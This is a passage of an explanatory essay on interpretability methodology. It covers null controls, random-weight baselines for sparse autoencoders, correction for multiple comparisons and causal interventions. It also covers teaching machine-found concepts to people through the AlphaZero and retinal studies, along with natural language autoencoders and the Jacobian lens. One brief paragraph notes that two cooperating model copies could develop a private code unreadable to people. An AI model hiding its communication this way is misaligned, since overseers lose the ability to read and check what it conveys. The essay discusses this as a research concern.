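Before looking for a pattern, researchers have to choose the standard of correctness and the outcome they will measure. The outcome can be strange, as long as they measure it the same way every time. Pierucci and colleagues suggest, for instance, the chance that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter "a".

A fixed standard is no help if something that carries no information can meet it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example from physics. Physicists often simplify a complicated system by following a few quantities, and one standard for a good simplification is that these quantities predict their own future. A description that assigns the number 0 to every state predicts its own future perfectly, because the next number is also 0. This description passed the test on 124 of 129 published chaotic systems,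 and failed on the other five only because of a numerical problem. It failed on all 129 when the researchers also required a description to preserve information about quantities they had chosen beforehand. A feature in a network that never changes would predict its own future just as well, so it is worth trying any standard on something known to carry no information.

Researchers also need to choose their analysis before they see the results. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared many defensible ways of locating the part of a network that produces a behaviour. Even among analyses that found circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs differed on which band of layers was mainly responsible. Someone who chose the analysis after seeing the results could pick whichever one supported their claim.

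### Testing on new examples

A search through thousands of features will find some that fit the available examples by luck. Researchers therefore hold back some data, where patterns that fit only by luck should fail. In its study of language models, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used 60% of the text to train sparse autoencoders, 20% to decide what each feature responded to, and the last 20% to test what the features do.

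This test misleads when the held-out data have too much in common with the rest. If one X-ray of a patient is in the training data and another is in the held-out data, a network can succeed by recognising the patient. If every boat in the collection is on open water, a network that detects only water will appear to detect boats. The relabelling experiment makes random error an unlikely explanation for fragile patterns in photographs, but it doesn't show that those patterns would work with a different camera.

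Data from another hospital, website or camera provide a harder test. A real regularity can also fail this test, because some regularities hold only in certain settings. For example, English spelling rules are real but don't apply to Finnish text.

Held-out data also become less useful as a test with repeated use. A researcher who tries 100 versions of a feature on the same held-out examples and keeps the best one has used those examples to select the feature, so they no longer test it independently.

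### Searching where there is nothing to find

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. When an analysis tests enough places, some will appear to respond by chance, and this one did not correct for that.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the effect with a version of BERT, an older language model, whose weights are random. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of comparisons should remove the correlations. The probe probably succeeded because even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives, and a word like "awful" suggests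 that the review is negative.

A network with random weights can serve as a null model because it has no learned structure. If researchers apply the same analysis to both networks and find as much in the null model as in the trained one, the analysis can't show that training produced what they found in the trained network.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this comparison on sparse autoencoders. They took open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and made copies with random weights. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the originals and the copies. They picked 100 features from each autoencoder and scored each feature by how well a language model's description of it predicted which marked words had activated it.

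In many cases, particularly with the larger models, the descriptions of features worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. Scores were close to chance in a control that gave each occurrence of a word fresh random numbers, so the scoring did not accept every description. An ordinary random network starts from the same numbers each time a word occurs, so a feature can pick that word out. In the largest model before any training, for example, one feature responded to "papers" and another to "trainers".

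The trained and random networks did differ in how many words activated a feature. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature that responds to a single word and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, but in every layer of the random copies, most features responded to only one word or a few. So sparse autoencoders may well find learned concepts in trained models, as Heap and colleagues accept, but a high interpretability score is not enough to show that they have.

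Even in a trained model, some of the apparent structure may come from the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept parts of autoencoders at or near their random starting values while training the rest. One version, with feature directions kept near their random starting values, scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. It also did about as well at editing facts, such as making a model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

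The limit was loose, though, because each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from where it started. One of the models has 2,304 activations at the point studied. In a space that large, a random direction starts almost at right angles to any given feature, with a similarity near 0. A turn of 37 degrees can raise the similarity to 0.6. When the directions were fixed, the score for editing facts was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary autoencoder. Learning the directions therefore helped, though random ones did surprisingly well.

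Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 features they had defined themselves, so they could check which ones the autoencoders recovered. In the more realistic of two versions, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders mostly missed the rare features. This matters for finding unfamiliar concepts, because a concept that everyone has overlooked may well be rare.

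### Choosing a fair comparison

Different null models test different explanations. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two in a study that changes a model's activations along a chosen direction. For the first, the researchers shuffle the labels and run the same procedure to find a direction. If this direction has the same effect as the original, the procedure alone is responsible. For the second, they draw random directions that match the typical spread of the model's activations. If those have the same effect, almost any ordinary change to the activations at that point would produce it.

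Shuffling labels can show that a probe has found a real association, but not whether that association comes from a confounder in the dataset. In *Molecules Meet Language* (2026), probes predicted chemical properties from a model's representations of molecules. With shuffled labels they predicted almost nothing, so the association was real. But the probes' directions were much closer to the directions for confounders than random directions were. Correcting for the confounders reduced this overlap but didn't eliminate it.

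Matched random directions can also fail. In some families of models, a few activations are far larger than the rest, which makes almost all the matched directions point the same way. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) tried two reasonable fixes while measuring how much a direction linked to refusing requests overlaps with a set of others. The fixes led to opposite conclusions, because the refusal direction scored higher than the comparison directions after the first (0.20 against 0.10) but lower after the second (0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55).

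Circuit size can also distort a comparison. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, 73% of pairs of analyses of a model's behaviour at first disagreed, compared with 68% of pairs of random circuits. However, the largest random circuits touched every component of the network, so they could only lead to one conclusion. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of the real pairs disagreed, compared with 42% of the random pairs.

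### Allowing for the size of the search

Suppose, in an invented example, that researchers push a model's activations along a candidate direction and measure how much its behaviour shifts. The shift is larger than for any of 200 matched random directions. If the candidate were just another random direction, it would have a 1 in 201 chance of coming first:

p = 1/(200 + 1) ≈ 0.005

That is good evidence if the researchers had chosen this direction beforehand. Now suppose they had searched 5,000 directions and picked it because it came first. Even if none of the 5,000 were special, they should expect about

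5,000 × 1/201 ≈ 25

of them to beat all 200 random directions.

One remedy is a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of even one false success below 5%, each of the 5,000 directions would need a p-value of 0.05/5,000, or 0.00001. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, the smallest p-value that B random comparisons can give is 1/(B + 1), so this would take 99,999 random directions. Retesting only the 25 candidates on new prompts takes less computation. The threshold is then 0.05/25, or 0.002, which a candidate can reach by beating 499 new random directions.

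Testing on new prompts removes directions that ranked first through luck with the original prompts. It won't remove a random direction that really has a large effect, perhaps because it happens to overlap with something the model uses, since that direction will do well on new prompts too. To estimate how many successes are of this kind, researchers can run the whole search on 5,000 random directions and count how many succeed. If the random set gives 25 successes and the real candidates give 60, then about 25 of the 60, or 42%, may be no better than random.

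*Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) applies this idea to a search for early signs of how conditions develop over a winter. Tests on held-out winters removed relationships that did not recur, but did not correct for the number of relationships searched. The researchers therefore shuffled the outcomes 100 times, never pairing a starting date with an outcome from its own winter, and repeated the entire search each time. The average number of discoveries in the shuffled data is an estimate of how many discoveries in the original data are false.

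### Changing the activations

A pattern can pass all these tests even if the model never uses it, so the next step is an intervention. Pierucci and colleagues state the condition as

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

Here Z is the candidate, Y is the outcome and δ is the size of the change. The condition is met if changing the candidate makes the outcome more or less likely. "Do" means that researchers set the candidate's value themselves rather than waiting for inputs that produce it. Suppose a feature is active in texts about rain, where the model often writes "umbrella". "Umbrella" is then more likely when the feature is active, even if the feature has no effect on it. If researchers raise the feature during a text about cooking and "umbrella" becomes no more likely, the feature fails the condition for that outcome.

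Almost any large change to a model's activations will alter its output, so an altered output alone is weak evidence that the changed structure is more than noise. Researchers need to compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size, made to the same inputs. They also need to decide what would count as switching a representation off. On a scale from negative to positive mood, for example, zero would mean a neutral mood, so setting the value to zero would not stop the model from representing mood.

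Pierucci and colleagues suggest measuring the strength of the evidence with a Bayes factor. It is the probability of the data if the candidate has an effect of its own, divided by their probability if the intervention only causes general disruption:

BF = P(data | specific effect) / P(data | general disruption)

In another invented test, researchers compare the candidate with a random change ten times, and the candidate has the larger effect nine times. If both changes only cause general disruption, each should win half the time, and the probability of nine wins for the candidate is about 1%. If the candidate has a specific effect of unknown strength, and we treat every win rate as equally likely, the probability of nine wins is 1/11, or about 9%, because all totals from 0 to 10 are equally likely. The ratio of these probabilities, called the Bayes factor, is 9.3 in favor of a specific effect.

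The Bayes factor depends on what the researchers assume. If they had expected a win rate of exactly 90%, the same nine wins would have given a Bayes factor of about 40. For this reason, Pierucci and colleagues want researchers to specify both explanations before evaluating the evidence. A Bayes factor also differs from the probability that the effect exists. Someone who gave the candidate a 1% chance beforehand should raise that to only about 9% after a Bayes factor of 9.3.

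### Features that match but do nothing

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024), Menon, Krueger and colleagues found features that would have looked convincing if the researchers had not tested them with an intervention. They trained small language models on artificial languages with simple rules. One language consisted of arithmetic expressions with the operator first, so that "+ 2 3" means 2 + 3. To finish an expression, a model has to keep track of how many parts are still missing, such as one after "+ × 2 3".

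Menon and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that was active when an expression was missing exactly one part, with a correlation of 0.972. They then held the feature at its maximum, zero or the negative of its maximum while the model completed unfinished expressions. If the model used this feature to count, a high value should have made it stop after one more part. In the four examples they give, the expressions needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more parts, and the model wrote exactly that many at every setting. In a model of simplified English, a feature for adjectives had a correlation of 0.985, but changing it had essentially no visible effect on the text.

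The first model must have kept count somehow, because it finished the expressions correctly. It may have stored the count in several places, or in a form that the autoencoder only partly captured. The experiment therefore shows only that this feature does not control the count. The models were also tiny and the languages artificial, so such features may be more or less common in large models.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested features in two Pythia models trained on ordinary text. The researchers selected features that were active mainly before a particular token, using a test that rejected all 16 fake features they had made to challenge it. They then removed each selected feature's contribution and checked whether the model got worse at predicting that token specifically. It clearly did for 45% of 405 features, compared with 0.5% of control features that were active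 about as often. A strong correlation is therefore useful evidence that the model uses a feature to predict a token, but more than half of the features with such a correlation failed the causal test.

Some of those features may still matter. If two parts of a network can each do a job alone, removing either one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither is involved. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites cases in which other parts of a network compensated for one that researchers had removed. It also cites causal analyses that produced explanations for random networks. Korznikov and colleagues were able to edit facts using near-random directions. Researchers therefore need to compare the results of interventions with null models too.

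### Looking in other models

A structure that appears in only one network may be an accident of its random starting weights. Researchers can train another network with different starting weights, and preferably on different data, and look for the structure there. Any match is unlikely to be exact. The networks that learned to add modulo 113 all used rotation, but with different frequencies, so researchers who compared only the frequencies would have missed what the networks had in common.

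Overall similarity can also make a wrong match look right. Suppose two models both arrange the weekdays on a circle, and someone matches Monday in the first model with Thursday in the second, Tuesday with Friday, and so on. The distances between days agree perfectly, even though every day is matched with the wrong one. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* found the same weakness in linear CKA, a popular measure of how similar two sets of activations are. Randomly rotating the proposed match between the two sets doesn't change the CKA score. A test that accepted a high score on either CKA or a second measure passed 12 of 20 deliberately wrong matches between Pythia models.

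The researchers then made a change in one model, used the proposed match to make the corresponding change in the other, and checked whether the outputs changed in the same way. This intervention test rejected every wrong match and accepted the right one in all four cases.

It is unclear how much independently trained models agree in general. Pierucci and colleagues describe Huh and colleagues' hypothesis that models approach a shared representation of reality as they become more capable. Gröger and colleagues found much weaker evidence for this after adjusting for model size, although models still tended to agree about which items are close neighbours. If the models learned from the same data, their agreement is only weak evidence that a concept isn't an accident of that data. If a concept appears in only one model, that model may have learned something the others missed.

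### Checking against the world

Researchers need to test predictions about new measurements to find out whether a pattern corresponds to anything outside the models. Goodfire did this by testing its fragment-length formula for Alzheimer's disease on people from another study.

A prediction should concern an effect large enough to matter, because with enough data even a tiny flaw in an instrument becomes statistically significant. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* shows this with a method that infers a missing quantity from the gap between what enters a system and what leaves it. When the researchers required only statistical significance, the method reported small calibration errors as missing quantities. When they also required the gap to exceed the usual noise, these false alarms disappeared. In a case with a real hidden charge of 1.200 per event, the method estimated 1.192.

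A failed prediction doesn't show that the model lacks a concept, and some concepts aren't about the outside world. For instance, researchers can check a count of the characters in a line only against the text.

### Describing the pattern

Descriptions come last because people who have already seen the examples can usually find a description that fits, as may have happened with the V-shape neuron. In the study by Korznikov and colleagues, one near-random feature received the description "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". A description should therefore predict new cases better than descriptions of features from a null model do.

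Pierucci and colleagues count it as evidence for an unfamiliar concept if a candidate's descriptions keep changing while its measured behaviour stays the same. The difficulty could also come from the tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features lie along directions and that few are active at once. The tool may split a concept with another shape into pieces, as happened with the curve of rhymes. Before calling a concept unfamiliar, researchers should try a method with different assumptions and check for ordinary obstacles to interpretation, such as text in an encoding they haven't decoded. They can also test whether people learn to apply the concept through practice, even if nobody can put it into words.

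### Which explanations can the tests separate?

The table gives the result to expect from each test under four explanations of a strange pattern, if researchers carry out the test well.

| Test | Unfamiliar but correct structure | Accident of the dataset | Artefact of the analysis method | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New examples from the same source | Passes | Passes | Often passes | Fails |
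| Examples from another source | Usually passes | Usually fails | Often passes | Fails |
| Comparison with null models | Stronger in the trained model | Stronger in the trained model | As strong in a suitable null model | No consistent difference |
| Intervention, compared with random changes | Specific effect | Specific effect | Usually no specific effect | No effect that repeats |
| Independently trained models | Often present | Present if they share the data | Often present with the same method | Absent |
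| Predictions about the world | Correct | Correct only where the accident holds | Usually no better than chance | No better than chance |

Correct structure and accidental patterns in a dataset are the hardest to tell apart. A network learns and uses both, so null models and interventions give the same results for each. Only data from elsewhere can distinguish them, but all the available data may share the accidental pattern, as when hospitals choose X-ray views in the same way. Researchers would then have to collect data without the pattern, for instance by taking both views of the same patients.

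An artefact of the method is hard to tell from real structure when nobody knows which null model is fair, as with the two repairs that led to opposite conclusions about refusal. A second method helps only if its assumptions are different. Two sparse autoencoders, for example, could produce matching results because both split activations into directions.

A weak or rare structure can also look like random error. Suppose a real concept raises a model's success rate on certain questions from 50% to 60%, and researchers find only 20 such questions. They should expect 12 correct answers, but a model that was guessing would get 12 or more about a quarter of the time. The difference would be obvious with 1,000 questions, but a rare concept may not apply to that many.

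## Can people learn a concept that a machine found first?

People can sometimes learn to apply a distinction before anyone can describe it, so researchers can test an unnamed machine concept by trying to teach it. If people study a model's examples and then do better on new ones, the examples probably had something in common. The best-known experiment of this kind, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (PNAS, 2025), taught four chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero. Schut (2025) gives a longer account in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*.

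### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that follows many possible lines of play. Schut and colleagues had AlphaZero play 1,308 games from a wide range of openings. They then compared two late versions of the program, both stronger than any human player, and picked out 3,974 positions in which the two chose different moves and the choice affected the stronger version's evaluation.

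For each position, the search gives a line that AlphaZero chose and worse lines that it rejected. Write z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> for the network's activations at step t of the chosen line, and z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> for those at the same step of a rejected line. The researchers looked for a direction v with

v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> at every step t

The idea is that if a concept motivates a plan, it should be more strongly present all the way along the chosen line.

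Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the chosen line passes through (2, 1) and (3, 1) while the rejected line passes through (1, 2) and (1, 3). The direction (1, −1) meets the condition because it gives 1 and 2 for the chosen line and −1 and −2 for the rejected one. The direction (1, 0) also meets it. One of the layers the researchers searched has 16,384 neurons, so a huge number of directions will fit any single position, and most will be useless in other positions.

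The first filter therefore checked whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training, that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions that best illustrated the concept. It trained on some of those positions by imitating the final version's preferences, and the researchers tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained a student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students learned a concept faster from positions that illustrated it than from random ones. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

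The second filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They extracted the same number of main directions from each set and tried to rebuild the concept's direction as a weighted sum of them. The novelty score is

(error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive no matter how many directions they used to compute it, which removed 27.1% of the concepts. A positive score shows that the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games. People may still know the concept, since grandmasters might understand an idea but rarely get to use it.

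### Four grandmasters

One of the four grandmasters was rated between 2600 and 2700, and the other three between 2700 and 2800, close to the top of world chess. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles at random between the first and last stages and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

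Schut gives the scores as percentages, and the number of puzzles in each stage makes it possible to work out the counts:

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |
| All | 25% (13 of 52) | 46% (24 of 52) |

All four grandmasters improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how much the average could vary by chance) of 0.12. That looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for 11 extra correct answers spread over 13 concepts in this way. The average gain could still be as much as 2.7 times the standard error, so luck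 alone is not a very likely explanation.

A bigger problem is that the players were given no puzzles on concepts they hadn't studied. They may have learned, more generally, to look for the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play. Schut doubts that this had much effect, because top players already work with chess programs regularly. But the grandmasters, unlike the student networks, had no comparison group that practised on random positions.

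The players' comments give some idea of what they learned. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. This leaves a weakness near Black's king, which makes a queen sacrifice work in one possible line. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the move "clever". On puzzles for this concept, the score rose from zero to two out of four.

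Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, and Schut acknowledges that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The researchers also looked for named chess concepts that tend to occur in the same positions. The strongest links were to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which are too general to identify the concept. So the grandmasters may have learned something that neither they nor the researchers could state.

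AlphaZero may also differ from people mainly in how it weighs familiar concepts. It seems to give less weight to material and more to space and active pieces. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about playing for space while behind in material, but rejected such a move after the lesson because Black could try to keep the extra material. A program that weighs familiar concepts differently can play very strange moves, perhaps including AlphaGo's move 37, without having any new concepts.

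### Men's eyes and women's eyes

Medical images allow a larger test. Ophthalmologists photograph the retina, at the back of the eye, to look for disease, but they knew of no way to tell a patient's sex from the picture. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported a network that could do it with an AUC of 0.97. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had replicated this. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) then reported a model with an AUC of 0.93 in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. It classified 86.5% of photographs correctly, and 78.6% of those from an outside source.

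In 2023, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to find out what such a network detects and teach it to people (*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*). Their own network, trained and tested on only 4,746 photographs, reached AUCs of just 0.66 and 0.73 on two sets of new photographs. A copy trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

Delavari and colleagues used one tool to highlight the areas that most affected the network's answer, and another to alter photographs until the network classified them more strongly as male or female. The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and a sharper optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The researchers used these pictures only as a source of ideas. They wrote down 14 differences that they could measure, such as the total length of the vessels, and tested them on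 100 photographs that they had not used to train the network. Nine of the differences appeared there, and five of those appeared again in another 400 photographs after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Men's retinas had longer vessels with more branches and more branching points, more vessel coverage in the upper quarter nearest the temple, and a darker ring around the optic disc.

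They then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Each person saw 100 pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and had to pick the man's. The lesson took about 15 minutes and consisted of a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback. The figures after the lesson come from Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024):

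| Group | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | about 66% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | about 66% |

The AUC is the chance of ranking a pair like this correctly, so we can compare these percentages directly with the networks' scores. After the lesson, people did about as well as the network had on the harder of its two test sets, though the photographs were different. Ipek Oruç, who led the research, takes the remaining errors to mean there are more differences to discover. The larger networks' much higher scores are better evidence for this than the gap between 66% and 100%, because even a perfect observer might not be able to classify every eye.

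This study gives stronger evidence of learning than the chess experiment because it had 57 people and 100 pairs in each test. But everyone received both the presentation and the practice, so we don't know how much the five differences helped. People might have picked up other cues from the feedback. Pictures of the network's behaviour suggested the five differences, but Delavari and colleagues did not show that the network uses them. The cues are easy to understand once someone points them out. The ophthalmologists had no reason to look at them before, and their medical training gave them no advantage.

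### Giving the model a new word

The lesson on retinas worked partly because researchers could already describe the differences. With a language model, the description may come from the model itself. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed inventing new words for this purpose. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the proposal on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google.

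The researchers added a new token to Gemma's vocabulary. Its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model, started as a copy of the embedding for a neutral word such as "accurate". They trained only this embedding and kept the rest of the model fixed, so the new word had to work through what the model had already learned. Each training example was a question that ended by asking for an answer of the new kind, followed by an answer that showed the concept. To teach a word for single-sentence answers, for example, they used answers that were almost all one sentence long.

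They measured success as the share of the difference between the model's usual answers and the training answers that the word made up:

(score with the new word − usual score) / (score of the training answers − usual score)

Gemma usually wrote 42.9 sentences per answer, while the training answers averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, cutting Gemma's answers to about two sentences.

Next, the researchers asked the model what the new word meant. For a word trained on incorrect answers, it replied that such answers lack "complete, coherent, or meaningful" content, although it had never seen a description of the word. A model can make up an explanation, so they checked each one with what they call plug-in evaluation, in which they replaced the new word in the prompt with the model's own description of it. The fuller descriptions came from a second model, Gemini, which summarised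 Gemma's replies to twelve questions. The table gives the share of the gap that each version closed:

| Concept | New word | Full description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

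The full descriptions usually worked nearly as well as the word. The exception was the word that made the model use "like" all the time, which shows that a model can learn to do something without being able to describe it well.

Some synonyms worked even though people would not have chosen them. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. In an early trial, Gemma produced "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant a single-sentence answer. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

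"Lack" closed about 65% of the gap, but asking Gemma for "a text answer" closed 60%, and "text" has no obvious link with brevity either. Perhaps many odd words in that position make the model write less, though "record" had no effect. Testing a set of random words would have shown how unusual "lack" is, much as researchers use random directions for comparison when they change a model's activations. And even if "lack" does mean brevity to these models, it is a strange word for a concept people already have.

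One concept was harder to state in human terms. The researchers trained a word for answers to which Gemini gives a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt instead. Part of this success came from brevity, because 63% of the answers were also short. When the prompt also asked for more numbers, only 4% were short, and the share with a higher probability than the reference fell to 24%. The experiment shows that a word can stand for a concept defined by a machine's behaviour, but people had specified that concept in advance. To use the method for discovery, researchers would need examples of a concept they have not yet identified, like the chess positions from AlphaZero.

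### Turning activations into sentences

Two methods from 2026 start with the activations instead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model. The first writes a description of a list of activations from the original model, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that researchers can't check a description directly, because they don't know what the activations mean, but they can check how well the second copy rebuilds the activations.

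The score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

Suppose an activation is 2 for one text and 4 for another. Guessing the mean of 3 both times gives an average squared error of 1. Rebuilding the values as 2.5 and 3.5 gives an error of 0.25, so the score is 0.75. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the two copies on summaries of the text that produced the activations, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Training them together raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

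The researchers also intervened while Claude Opus 4.6 was writing the second line of a rhyme. The description suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another case, an early version of the model answered English questions in Russian, and descriptions of why it did so led the researchers to faulty training data.

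The score doesn't require the descriptions to make sense to people, so the two copies could develop a private code, as cooperating agents sometimes do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept the text readable by starting from ordinary summaries and penalising the first copy for drifting from its earlier way of writing. This makes the descriptions more useful but gives the model less freedom to express anything unfamiliar. If no words fit a concept, it may end up in the 20 to 40% of the variance that the descriptions miss, along with any noise.

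A machine concept may also appear under a familiar name that fits only roughly. Descriptions of a model's activations often get the theme right but the details wrong, for example by naming a particular king when the text mentioned only the dynasty. A reader who doesn't know the right answer has trouble telling an invented detail from a poor translation of something real. Rewording a description could help reveal a private code. If the second copy of the model relies on the ordinary meaning, it should still be able to rebuild the activations from the reworded description.

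### Words the model is ready to say

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the other method, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. In outline, if h is the list of activations in a middle layer, the lens calculates

scores = U J h

Here J approximates the effect of the remaining layers on h, and U is the model's own matrix for turning its final activations into a score for each token. The highest scores show which words the activations make the model more likely to output. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and treats the middle layer as if it were the last. The words the Jacobian lens finds often stand for things the model is reasoning about, even when they appear in neither the prompt nor the next words of the answer.

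Researchers judge the method by whether changing these representations affects what the model can report and work out. In an experiment described in Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an intervention disrupted a model's ability to report that a text was in Spanish and to reason with that fact, but not its automatic processing of the language. The model therefore seems to use the same fact in two ways. According to Dehaene and Naccache's *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the reportable representations lie in a band of intermediate layers. Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open model and wrote one of the outside commentaries in a set by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues.

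The lens can output only tokens in the model's vocabulary. A concept without a word could show up as a mixture of loosely related words, or not at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make the same criticism of the logit lens and its variants. Natural language autoencoders avoid part of the problem because they can write whole sentences. The Spanish experiment also shows that a model can use information that the lens's representations do not carry. If a model has concepts that people lack, they may well be in this information, which appears in neither the model's output nor the lens's.

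### What a failed lesson shows

A successful lesson is stronger evidence that a concept is real than a failed lesson is that it's noise. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model's examples share a real structure. If they do, a lesson works 40% of the time, because teaching is difficult, and if they don't, people still appear to improve 2% of the time by luck. A successful lesson then raises the chance of real structure to 95%, while a failed one lowers it only to 38%.

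If people succeed on new examples, they have learned something that works, but it may not be the concept the model uses. For instance, people could learn to recognise a patient's recorded race from the way a hospital takes its X-rays, while a network relies on something else. Researchers could test whether people and the model tend to make mistakes on the same new examples, and whether changing the feature that people use also changes the model's answers. Both should happen if people and the model share a concept.

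The chess experiment gives a good reason not to conclude much from people's failure to learn a concept. Every concept had already passed the test with a student network, so its examples contained something that at least one learner could use. Yet the grandmasters did not improve on five of the 13 concepts. They may have had too little teaching, since they studied only four puzzles for each concept, while the student network went through its examples 50 times. Or those concepts may be hard for people in particular. Testing more players with more puzzles would help to show which explanation is right.

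Someone could also learn a concept but, out of habit, not use it. Schut noticed that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but then chose a different one, which counted as wrong. They may have recognised the idea without trusting it. Asking them both which move they preferred and which move AlphaZero would play would help distinguish a failure to recognise the idea from a reluctance to use it.

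## Could some machine concepts be impossible to translate?

People may fail to learn a machine concept because the lesson was short or the examples were poor. An alien concept is one that people could not translate adequately with any lesson, notation or amount of time. Nobody has confirmed an example of one. The debate relies mostly on general arguments about what descriptions can cover and what would count as a concept, with some indirect evidence from comparing models with people and with each other.

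### More distinctions than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues start by counting distinctions and descriptions. At any point in its computation, a network has an internal state, given by its activations. A distinction sorts the possible states into two groups, so choosing a distinction means choosing a set of states. A description is a finite string of symbols, whether in English, mathematics or computer code.

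All finite strings fit in a single endless list, with the one-symbol strings first, then the two-symbol strings, and so on. If a network has infinitely many possible states, its distinctions don't fit in any such list. Cantor's theorem establishes this with a method for constructing a distinction that a given list lacks. In this invented example, a plus marks the states that belong to the set:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
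|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description A | + | − | + | + |
| Description B | − | − | + | − |
| Description C | + | + | + | − |
| Description D | − | + | − | − |
| Missing distinction | − | + | − | + |

The last row differs from A on state 1, from B on state 2, from C on state 3 and from D on state 4. Continuing this way down the endless list produces a distinction that differs from every description on at least one state. Some distinctions therefore have no finite description.

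### What a network can draw

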